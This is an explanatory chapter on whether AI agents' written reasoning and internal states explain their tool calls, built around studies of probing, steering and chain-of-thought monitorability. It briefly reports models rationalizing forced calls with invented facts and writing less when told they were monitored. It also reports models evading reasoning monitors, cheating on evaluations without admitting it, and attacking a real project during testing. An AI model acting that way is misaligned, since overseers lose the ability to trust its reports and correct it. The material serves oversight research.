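Many current models write out reasoning before they call a tool, and a developer who can read it will look there for why the agent made the call. This reasoning has an advantage over the confessions of the Replit and PocketOS agents, because the model wrote it before acting and could not fit it to a known outcome. But the model may already have been inclined to make the call before it wrote the reasoning, which could then be an argument for a choice that something else had largely determined.

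Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (April 2026) asked in *Therefore I am. I Think* whether reasoning models decide before or after they think. They studied a simple decision, whether to call a tool at all, in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The requests came from two benchmarks. In the first, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool (about 57 percent of cases), answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that no tool fits. The second combined two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple tasks that the tools could solve and one with requests that the tools did not match.

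### Reading the decision before the first word

The researchers let each model respond normally and noted whether it called a tool. They then took its hidden states just before the first reasoning token, at several points during the reasoning, and at the end. For each of these points, and for layers sampled throughout the model, they trained a linear probe:

ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

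Here x is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, and ŷ is the estimated probability that the model will call a tool. The researchers tested each probe on cases it had not been trained on.

They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Before the models had generated any reasoning, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. It dropped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The drop may mean that the reasoning made the decision less settled, but it could also occur because a hidden state in mid-sentence has to carry information about the next few words as well.

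The high early score is less surprising given that the request and the tool list are already in the context. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a person could guess the outcome from the prompt alone. The probe may be detecting whether a tool fits the request, which the model's decision depends on, rather than the decision itself. On BFCL, the two kinds of case also come largely from different parts of the benchmark, so a probe could partly learn to tell those parts apart. A classifier trained only on the text of the prompts would help show how much of the score comes from such clues.

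### Pushing the decision the other way

To test whether the early signal affects the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models. They averaged the hidden states just before the reasoning, separately for cases with and without a tool call, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = μ<sub>tool</sub> − μ<sub>no tool</sub>

They then added a multiple of this vector to the hidden state at one layer:

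h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward a call and a negative α away from one. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for tool cases and (1, 2) for the others. The vector would be the difference between them, (2, −1), and adding it once to the average for the other cases would give the average for tool cases.

The researchers used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM on BFCL, where larger hidden states called for 10, 20 and 30. Each test had 100 cases that they had kept out of both the probe training and the calculation of the vector. At full strength, steering changed the action in these shares of cases:

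| Model and benchmark | Call became no call | No call became call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent, although the lowest full-strength rate in its detailed results is 11 percent. As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, judging whether statements are true. This vector changed none of the actions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and is unlikely to come from ordinary variation between runs.

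However, the steering was very strong. A strength of 1 would move the average state without a call to the average state with a call. A strength of 12 goes twelve times as far, probably well beyond anything the model encounters in normal use. At a strength of 4, the rates were between 3 and 16 percent.

The timing matters more for the question of whether the decision or the reasoning came first. The researchers calculated the vector from the state before the reasoning, but they added it while the model processed the prompt and throughout its output, so it was still affecting the model when the model reached the call. A stricter test would add the vector only before the first reasoning token.

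Another result suggests that the reasoning influenced the model's actions. Full-strength steering changed 26 to 62 percent of Qwen's actions when it reasoned, and 18 to 29 percent when reasoning was turned off. Turning it off should have made little difference if the text only described a choice the model had already made. The vector probably led the model to write arguments for the new action, which the model then acted on. This isn't certain, because the longer output also gave the vector more tokens to influence.

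### Reasons for a forced call

In one test, a user asked Qwen to "play baby Shark", and the only tool was `set_volume`. Without steering, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no way to play music, and it told the user so. With steering toward a call, it again wrote that the tool didn't match the request, but added that the user might be asking to play the song through `set_volume`. It concluded, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and made the call.

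To see how common this was, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered response with the original and pick one of six descriptions. Across the four settings, the two judges agreed on the description of 161 induced calls. In 108 of these, the model made up facts, parameter values or user wishes in its reasoning. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds, as in the song example. These two groups make up 97 percent of the 161 calls.

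The reasoning looked different when steering suppressed a call. Of the 88 suppressed calls on which the judges agreed, only 4 had invented support and 23 had a fluent argument with no visible conflict. In the other 61, the text hedged at length or wavered between actions. For instance, when a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen originally searched for one straight away. Under steering, its text was nearly three times as long, raised doubts about whether the city needed a state, and asked the user for more information, so a reader would at least have noticed something odd.

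The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, and this may have made them more likely to see invented support. They were probably still right about cases like the song, where anyone can compare the reasoning with the request.

Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalization and conclude that written reasoning may mislead readers about why a model acted. In one sense, though, the text about the song did explain the call, since the model wrote that it should set the volume and then set it. The text left out the vector that had made the model write that, but the model had never been given a description of the vector to report. Nobody adds such vectors in normal use, so the experiment shows that a model can write fluent reasons for a choice with an outside cause, but not how often this happens at a company like the online shop.

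### How firm the early choice is

The decision the probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read at the end in more than 80 percent of cases. By comparison, always guessing that the model would call a tool would be right 57 percent of the time on When2Call, if the models followed the benchmark's labels. The early and final readings matched less often for a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers did not steer because its architecture would have required a different technique.

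In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the original reasoning was longer on average in cases where steering changed the decision than in cases where it did not. When the researchers steered Qwen toward making calls on When2Call, for example, the original reasoning averaged 420 tokens in the cases that changed and 158 in those that did not. A likely explanation is that the model decides obvious cases early and writes more about cases that could go either way. Risk owners mostly investigate these less obvious cases, so an average over all requests probably understates how much the reasoning matters in a disputed case.

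In Maria Lopez's case, there was never any doubt that the agent would call a tool. A probe just before the refund step would presumably have predicted a call with near certainty, without showing why the order number would be 4417. Predicting which tool the agent will choose requires a different kind of probe. Both main models are also small, and larger ones may use their reasoning differently.

### Evidence that the text is informative

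Mayne and colleagues found in experiments that self-explanations help predict a model's answers. They repeated the test using the written reasoning instead of the explanation addressed to the user, and reached the same conclusion. So the reasoning of those models contained information about how they would handle similar cases, even if it did not list every cause.

Written reasoning also helps people catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that gets 90 percent of each right scores 0.81. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents' reasoning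 helped outsiders correct the first account of the motive. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that their work would have been much harder without such transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

These findings are compatible with the steering results if readers use the reasoning text to answer the right question. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence, meaning why a model gave a certain response, from process, meaning what steps it took or what topics it considered. At the shop, the agent's reasoning might truthfully record that it searched by surname, found two orders and compared the items, which would be useful evidence about process. The same text could omit an influence, such as the agent being more likely to choose an order because it was at the top of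 the list.

Researchers also use the word "faithful" in another sense, and the two are easy to confuse. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a step of reasoning unfaithful if the evidence available to the agent does not support it. They measure the share of such steps in a run:

U = (1/L) Σ<sub>l</sub> 1[support for step l < ε]

L is the number of steps, ε is a threshold, and the bracket equals 1 for each step whose support falls below ε. Suppose the shop's agent writes "order 4417 is Maria's" and refunds that order because of it. The step is unfaithful in this sense, because the lookup result names Marco, but it is a faithful account of what caused the refund. Reasoning can also be true and well supported in every sentence but have no effect on the call. A product that advertises "faithful reasoning" may therefore check only whether the text agrees with the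 documents.

Unsupported steps matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that answers one question, because an agent can store its reasoning in memory and reuse it. Yuan and colleagues warn that such a mistake can spread through later decisions. If the shop's agent saved a note that 4417 was Maria's, its next run could repeat the error without looking up the order, and the reasoning in that run would look sound.

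### From reasoning to conclusion to action

A poker experiment helps locate where a model's reasoning and actions diverge. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and checked separately whether each stated conclusion followed from the reasoning and whether the action matched that conclusion.

Contradictions were rare in the second part. When the instructions required a line such as "DECISION: call", the action contradicted that line in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62 percent of responses that contained the line.

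The result was very different when Wang extracted the conclusion with a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. By this method, the mismatch was 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Gemini. Players often mention several options before they settle on one, and the program frequently picked the wrong phrase. It found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Gemini's.

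The same thing could easily happen at the shop. If the agent writes "I should issue the refund, though it might be best to send an email first" and then issues the refund, a search for the last recommendation finds the email, and the refund looks like a contradiction. At Haiku's rates, a review of 10,000 calls would flag about 2,600 mismatches with the phrase search and about 70 with an explicit line stating the conclusion. A risk owner who hears that an agent ignores its own reasoning a quarter of the time should first ask how the reviewers extracted its conclusions.

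Most of the trouble was in the first part. In a separate test, the models had to write down their estimated chance of winning (equity), the pot odds, the rule for using these numbers and a decision. Pot odds are the amount a player must pay to stay in, divided by the size of the pot after that payment. A player who must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

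In one hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, restated the rule correctly, and then called. It should have raised, because 0.42 is well above the rule's threshold of 0.217. Its stated reason was that the hand had only marginal strength. Mistakes like this, where the inputs were reasonable and the rule was correct but the conclusion was wrong, made up 33.4 percent of the 653 errors that Wang could classify. Another 37.8 percent involved a poor estimate of equity, and the rest were borderline decisions. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplied rules accounted for only 8.4 percent, so the pattern varies between models.

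When Haiku misapplied a rule, it erred toward caution in 99.5 percent of cases. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since any departure from an instruction to raise is more cautious than raising. But telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand, cut these mistakes from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, which suggests that hedging contributed to them. Asking for the four lines may itself have changed how the models played.

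The close match between conclusion and action does not show that the reasoning caused the action. The two would also match if the model had favored an action from the start and then written a conclusion to suit it. In the song example, the stated conclusion matched the call perfectly even though the researchers had forced the call. Testing for a cause requires changing the reasoning. Wang points to earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. An engineer at the shop could delete the sentence that assigns order 4417 to Maria and let the agent continue from there a hundred times, but only if the engineer can read and edit the model's reasoning.

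### Frontier models

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, described written reasoning as an imperfect but promising source for oversight and warned that it might be fragile. The warning was justified. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

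*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes findings that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do this in very long texts. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

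OpenAI has reported a similar decline. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Infobae, it acknowledges that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that in one test the model wrote less when told that someone was monitoring it. In a later study, described by the Russian business publication Инк, OpenAI cautions that a model's ability to alter its reasoning is not proof of deceit. In separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors. However, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

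An investigator can now infer less from what the reasoning before a tool call leaves out. If the text never mentions a manager's approval, the model may not have considered approval, or it may have considered it without writing that down. Even if the text mentions a rule, that is little evidence that the model followed it. When AISI tested five leading models for cheating, some wrote hardly any reasoning at the step in question, and others considered whether an action counted as cheating and then took it anyway, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

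Buyers can ask for evidence about a particular model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. Good results would justify giving the reasoning more weight, but they would not show what caused any single refund. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is also investigating ways to monitor a model's internal activity, because the visible text may not be enough.

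### What a deployer receives

All the experiments on written reasoning assume that someone can read it, but a company that rents its model often receives something else. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what providers documented as of May 2026:

| Provider | What the documentation offered |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A summary and the number of reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning |
| Anthropic | Full text, a summary or nothing, with a default that depends on the model |
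| Google | Reasoning shown beside the response in its Agent Studio console |

The entry for Anthropic differs from the company's current documentation, which says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers should therefore check the terms for the exact model they use, and check again after changing models.

A summary can omit the cause of a call even when the full reasoning mentions it. Suppose the full reasoning mentions the real cause in 80 of 100 cases, and the summary keeps it in 90 percent of those. The reader will then find the cause in only 72 cases. These figures are invented, and nobody at the shop could measure the real ones without the full text. When another model rewrites the reasoning in fluent prose, it may also remove a clumsy sentence that would reveal a weak argument, such as the suggestion that `set_volume` could play a song.

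The summary can fail altogether. In July 2026, a Claude Mythos model that AISI was testing attacked a real open-source project, which it had wrongly taken to be part of the test. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent's reasoning at one point apparently caused the summarizing model to refuse. Instead of a summary, the record contained a statement that the summarizer would not engage with plans for social engineering and compromised accounts. The statement revealed the general subject, but it replaced the agent's reasoning at a point where investigators would most want to read it.

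Even without the text, a sudden drop in the number of reasoning tokens before refund calls might be worth investigating.

The shop can avoid some confusion by labeling each stored entry as raw reasoning, a provider's summary or an explanation that the agent gave in a "reason" field, and by recording which setting was in force. An empty field needs a label too, because it could mean that the model wrote nothing, the provider withheld the text or the developer never asked for a summary. Without these labels, the head of customer operations could mistake a second model's summary for the agent's own reasoning about Marco's refund.

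## Reading the choice of tool from inside the model

Written reasoning can omit what led a model to choose a tool, and a company that rents its model may never receive the reasoning. But anything that influences the choice must act through the model's hidden states, because the model computes every token from them. Two studies from 2026 read tool decisions from hidden states and then changed the decisions by changing those states. One examined which tool a model picks, and the other whether it calls a tool at all. A risk owner would want an explanation of a single call after the fact, which neither study set out to provide.

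### A vector for each tool

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues gave models a list of 15 tools, such as `get_weather`, `translate` and `book_flight`, and a request that needed one of them. They also wrote the start of the answer, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model had to continue with the name of a tool.

At that point the researchers recorded the hidden state of the last token. For each tool, they averaged the states from two or three requests that needed it, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for `get_weather`. This average is the tool vector, and computing it requires no training. To read a new request, they compared its hidden state *h* with each tool vector *t* by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

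cos(h, t) = (h · t) / (‖h‖ ‖t‖)

The method predicts the tool whose vector is closest to the request's hidden state. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the tool vectors were (3, 1) for `get_weather` and (1, 2) for `create_note`. A new request with the state (2, 1) would have a similarity of 0.99 to the first and 0.80 to the second, so the method would predict `get_weather`.

To steer a call from one tool to another, the researchers added 0.7 times the steering direction, which is the difference between the two tool vectors, to the state. In the example, steering toward `create_note` moves the state from (2, 1) to (0.6, 1.7). Its similarity to `get_weather` falls to 0.61, and its similarity to `create_note` rises to 0.99.

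This is much gentler than the steering Esakkiraja and colleagues used to force or suppress calls, because Wu and colleagues changed only one hidden state, once, before the model wrote the tool's name. They tested all 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target among 15 tools, each on a request they had not used to build the vectors. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the target in 56 to 78 percent of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1 percent of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched no more than three pairs.

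Many of the failures occurred because the researchers made this change at the last layer, where it affects only the first token of the tool's name. Four of the 15 names begin with "get", so if steering pushes a weather request toward `get_news`, the model writes "get", as it would have done anyway, and then completes the name as `get_weather`. Because some names share a first token, only 165 of the 210 switches were possible, and the eight models achieved 72 to 99 percent of those.

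### More than a push toward a name

Steering at the last layer might work simply by raising the score of the target's name, which would reveal nothing about how the model chose. To check, the researchers built a second direction from the weights that turn hidden states into token scores. This direction only raises the score of the target's name relative to the original one. They added both directions at the same strength, at several layers, using a list in which every name had a different first token:

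| Model | Middle layer: tool vectors | Middle layer: name score only | Last layer: tool vectors | Last layer: name score only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 108 | 37 | 187 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 123 | 69 | 188 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 9 | 165 | 210 |

The figures are calls switched out of 210. At the last layer, the name-score direction switched every call, so switching calls there is not evidence of having found where the model represents its choice of tool. In the middle layers, the tool vectors switched more calls than the name-score direction did. When the researchers removed the part of the steering direction that affects the score of any listed tool's name, 92 to 100 percent of the middle-layer switches remained, compared with at most two switches at the last layer.

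This is good evidence that the models represent something about the choice before they convert it into a name. But the advantage lasts only a few layers. In Gemma, the name-score direction was ahead by 203 to 170 three layers later.

### What the vectors cannot distinguish

Reading the tool choice from inside the model was at best about as accurate as a method that never looks inside it. On the BFCL benchmark, cosine similarity to the tool vectors identified the right tool for 53 to 82 percent of requests, depending on the model. A small text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, identified it for 81 percent from the user's request alone. The three instruction-tuned models in this comparison wrote the correct tool themselves 90 to 95 percent of the time, while the reading identified it 53 to 74 percent of the time for those models.

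A hidden state that points to `get_weather` may therefore mean only that the user asked about the weather, which an investigator already knows from the transcript. The method is evidence about the model's choice only if it reveals something that the request does not.

Two further tests suggest that the hidden state reveals a little more than the topic of the request. In the first, the researchers deleted the tool that a request needed, without rewording the request, and looked at the 35 cases where three models picked another tool. The hidden state after the deletion predicted the replacement in 22 cases, while the state before the deletion predicted it in only 7, so the state depends on the available tools as well as the request. In the second, the researchers steered models between tools that all concerned airline bookings and so could not be told apart by topic alone. This switched 52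 percent of calls in Gemma 3 4B and 44 percent in Qwen 3 4B.

Steering between tools with nearly the same function was harder. Steering from `send_email` to `send_message` failed in all four trials on each of three models. The researchers attribute such failures to tool vectors that are almost parallel, but the two names also share their first word, and a last-layer change cannot switch between names that start the same way. Both causes probably contribute. `get_weather` and `fetch_weather` start with different words, and steering between them succeeded in two of four trials on each model. On a larger benchmark with ten similar tools per request, steering switched 64 to 68 percent of calls overall, but only 47 to 57 percent when the two tools were among the most alike.

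Results on real APIs were weaker still. The researchers took 15 from ToolBench, a collection of public APIs, with three in each of five domains such as finance. In the eight larger models, steering reached the right domain in 87 to 100 percent of pairs but the right API in only 23 to 37 percent. In three models they examined further, steering toward the average vector for the target's domain gave exactly the same successes and failures, so the specific tool's vector added nothing. Steering between two APIs in the same domain never worked. Again, the names within a domain shared their first token.

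The online shop's hard case is an example of this. `issue_refund` and `create_refund` both send a customer's money back, but only `issue_refund` needs a manager's approval. A tool vector could probably show that the agent was about to make a refund, but it might well not show which of the two tools the agent would use.

It also wouldn't have helped with Marco's refund, where the agent chose the right tool but the wrong order number. The researchers tried to steer an argument in Gemma 3 4B from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the tool the same, and the argument value didn't change in any of 30 trials. They altered only the model's state before the tool's name, so altering it at the argument itself might work better.

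### Warning signals and false alarms

The vectors can also flag calls that are likely to be wrong. The model is more likely to pick the wrong tool when a request's hidden state is about equally close to two tool vectors, so a small gap between the two highest similarities is a warning sign.

Across four models, this signal had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. This may sound usable, but an AUROC ignores how rare wrong calls are. Suppose an operator had held back the 30 percent of calls with the smallest gaps:

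| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All calls | 495 | 455 |
| Wrong calls | 20 | 61 |
| Calls held back | about 149 | about 137 |
| Wrong calls among them | 15 | 26 |
| Correct calls among them | about 134 | about 111 |

On Gemma, the signal would have caught three quarters of the errors, but nine in ten of its alarms would have been false. On Qwen, it would have missed more than half of the errors, and four in five of its alarms would have been false.

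As an agent makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the calls flagged are false alarms. The shop's agent makes about 6,000 tool calls a day. If 30 of them used the wrong tool and the signal worked as well as it did on Gemma, it would catch about 22 and also flag about 1,700 correct calls. Reviewing those correct calls for a minute each would take about 28 hours of work a day. The signal would be more useful for deciding which calls get a further automatic check, since computing it takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

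An alternative signal compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the full names of the two most likely tools, without using hidden states. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.88, and the researchers found no clear difference between the two signals on any of the four models. It takes longer to compute (138 to 446 milliseconds in their tests), but a provider could offer it without giving customers access to the model's internals.

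*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 86.4 percent accuracy for a detector that also reads hidden states to find faulty tool calls. Buying a detector based on its accuracy is risky, because one that never raised an alarm would have been 96 percent accurate on the Gemma calls above. A risk owner should ask how many errors the detector catches and how many correct calls it flags.

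Whether a task needs a tool at all seems easier to read from inside the model. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for this on six models. It counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without it.

### One verb that decides whether to call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied how a model decides whether to call a tool or answer in text. They mainly used Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. This model starts a tool call with a special marker, so the researchers could read the decision from its first token.

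An agent's prompt contains hundreds of tokens that might affect whether it calls a tool, so the researchers looked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. In coding tasks, changing one verb was enough. One prompt begins "Save the function body in solve.py" and its partner begins "Explore the function body in solve.py", but the rest is identical, including the code and the one available tool, `write_file`. "Save" leads to a call and "Explore" to a text answer. The researchers collected 500 such pairs, using 300 to develop their method and 200 to test it. They kept only pairs in which the verb reversed the decision, which gives a clear contrast within each pair but also makes near-perfect results more likely.

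They then used activation patching, which tests whether a particular hidden state carries a decision:

1. Run the "Save" prompt and store its hidden states.
2. Run the "Explore" prompt, but at one layer and one token, replace the hidden state with the stored one.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual, and check whether it now opens a tool call.

In early layers, replacing the state at the verb had the most effect. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its first word. Replacing that one state at layer 24 of 36 produced a tool call on every test prompt.

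Patching copies everything in the state, including anything irrelevant to the decision. To isolate the relevant part, the researchers subtracted the "Explore" state from the "Save" state in each of the 300 pairs and averaged the differences to get what they call the tool-call vector. Adding it at layer 24 produced a call on every test prompt that had led to text, and subtracting it stopped all the calls. In a separate control, a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7 percent of prompts at that layer, so a strong enough disturbance sometimes produces a call too, but far less often.

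### A default to call

One would expect "Save" to switch the call on. Gong and colleagues found that the main effect runs the other way: the scaffold already inclines the model to call, and "Explore" suppresses it. They measured the probability of a call with neutral verbs, such as "Handle" or "Consider", and with analysis verbs, such as "Explore" or "Discuss", while removing parts of the scaffold:

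| Scaffold | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool schema | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Without the format template | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The format template, which tells the model how to write a call, creates the default. The tool schema allows the request to override it, presumably because the model can then compare the request with what the tool does. The default also applies only when the message contains a task, since a greeting or an empty message led to no calls.

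To find the suppression inside the model, the researchers split the computation in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features, each of which responds to particular kinds of content. Features that were more active on analysis requests mostly opposed the tool-call vector. Switching off the five strongest raised the share of analysis prompts that led to a call from 3.0 to 25.5 percent, while switching off five random ones had no such effect. The five features therefore contribute to the suppression, but most of it remained when they were off.

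A verb's effect depends on the tool. "Review" led to a call in 4 percent of requests when the tool was `write_file` and in 100 percent when it was `submit_review`. An engineer should therefore be wary of turning the result into a list of safe and dangerous words.

The shop doesn't need access to hidden states to use the finding about the default. If its agent makes unnecessary calls, an engineer can shorten or reword the format template, replay some typical requests and count the calls again.

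### Weaker control in long runs

The coding prompts were short and had one tool. To test the vector in more realistic conditions, Gong and colleagues applied it at single decision points in simulated telecom support conversations with 16 to 43 tools and contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's calls. Adding it produced a call in 70.0 percent of the turns where the model would otherwise have answered in text. Random vectors changed the outcome in at most 1.5 percent of cases.

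Results varied widely across six other models, each with its own vector. Subtracting the vector suppressed 61 to 97 percent of their calls, and adding it induced calls in 7.5 to 92 percent of text turns. The weaker effects may be partly due to the vector's length. When the researchers moved Qwen3-8B's vector to web searches, database queries and emails, they adjusted its length for each and it worked every time, but they left the length unchanged in the long conversations. A decision in the middle of a long conversation may also depend on many more things than a decision at the start of a short one, where a single verb can have a large influence.

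Researchers can control a model's tool use without understanding the mechanism. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered tool use in five models with vectors of this kind. But the hidden states did not align with the vectors as consistently as expected, and different types of tool had largely different internal patterns. The paper does not establish why the steering works.

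### What would explain one call

Suppose the shop's agent used `create_refund` for a 340-dollar refund, so no manager saw it, and an engineer uses the model's internals to explain the choice to the head of customer operations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define such an explanation strictly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It must be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in the model, trace a chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false.

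Four tests matter most for her purposes. The hidden state should contain information about the choice that the request does not. Changing that part of the state should change the call. The explanation should cover why the agent used `create_refund` instead of `issue_refund`, rather than why it made a refund at all. She should be able to understand the explanation without training in machine learning.

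| Test | Tool vectors | Tool-call vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable | Weak: a text encoder with only the request does about as well | Partial: a probe separates the requests almost from the first layer, where it may only detect the verb |
| Causal | Good for single requests, untested inside a running agent | Very good for short prompts, uneven in long runs |
| Specific to the alternatives | Fair for different kinds of tool, poor for close substitutes | None: it covers only whether to call |
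| Intelligible | Easy to state ("this resembled other refund requests") but gives no reason | Fairly good: the template favours a call, and some requests suppress it |

Neither study would explain the $340 refund. The tool vectors relate to the choice between tools, but they are least reliable when the tools are as similar as these two. The tool-call vector does not relate to that choice.

The good results on causation also need careful interpretation. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) tested whether steering could correct wrong decisions in a setting where a model could call a tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline. On Phi-3.5, steering fixed 55 more decisions than it broke, but it broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched. A vector that moves a call in the desired direction may therefore have broad effects and not be the specific cause of that call.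 *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites a related problem, in which patching part of a hidden state changed the output through a normally dormant pathway. In that case, the experiment shows a way to produce the choice, but not how the model produced it.

More detail can make an explanation more accurate but less useful to people responsible for risk. When Gong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the decision from individual connections in Qwen3-8B, they needed 100,000 connections among 1,075 components to recover 81 percent of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand.

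In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of the bank Barclays present a monitor designed so that an auditor could inspect its output. It splits the model's hidden states into features, and a language model gives some of them short labels based on the texts that activate them most. A plain probe predicted tool use better, but it gives only a score, and the labels would be much easier to discuss in a meeting. However, when the researchers removed important features, they tested the effect on the monitor's prediction and not on the model's call, and they say this does not establish what causes the call. Readers of an incident report could easily mistake a label such as "outbound communication" for the reason for a call when it is only correlated with the call.

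Another limit on explaining one call is that sampling can involve chance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which uses the same definition as Ayonrinde and Jaburi, excludes the sampling method from what such an explanation covers. If the model gave `create_refund` a probability of 30 percent and the decoder happened to draw it, the hidden states can explain why the probability was 30 percent, but not why the decoder drew that tool.

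An engineer with full access to the model could still get further than either study did. If replaying the refund with a reworded description makes the agent choose `issue_refund`, activation patching between the two runs would show at which layer and token the description takes effect. The result would apply only to these two tools in this context. It may not be worth the effort, because the shop already knows from the replay which description to change.

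### Who can use these methods

The shop rents its model and has no access to the hidden states, so it would have to ask its provider to run any of these analyses and could not easily check the results. The two main studies tested open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well their findings apply to the much larger models that many companies rent.

The shop could use an open-weight model such as Gemma as a stand-in, giving it Marco's saved context and reading its hidden states, but these would explain only Gemma's choice. When Wu and colleagues applied a vector from Gemma directly to Qwen, it switched no calls.

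A company that runs its own model can use the methods, but this access creates a new risk. Wu and colleagues warn that an operator could redirect a tool call by changing a hidden state, and nothing in the generated response would indicate it. An ordinary trace would show a normal request followed by a normal call. The company should therefore record every change its software makes to hidden states, including the vector, layer and strength, and restrict who can make these changes.

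## What the EU AI Act and a banking framework require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to keep logs and arrange human oversight for some agents, and to explain some decisions to the people affected. None of these duties mentions a model's internal computation. A voluntary framework from the financial industry goes further and calls on companies to document why an agent selected a tool and rejected the alternatives, although hidden states cannot yet explain why an agent picked a tool such as `create_refund`.

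### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems, and for the general-purpose models inside them, also apply to agents. The strictest rules are for high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Some high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under other EU law, such as certain medical devices. The others are intended for specific uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, education, policing and credit.

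Refunds are not on the list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a customer-service agent that processes refunds becomes high-risk only if a company ties it to credit or insurance decisions. Otherwise, if the online shop sells in the EU, its main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, which has been required since August 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers the personal data in Maria's complaint.

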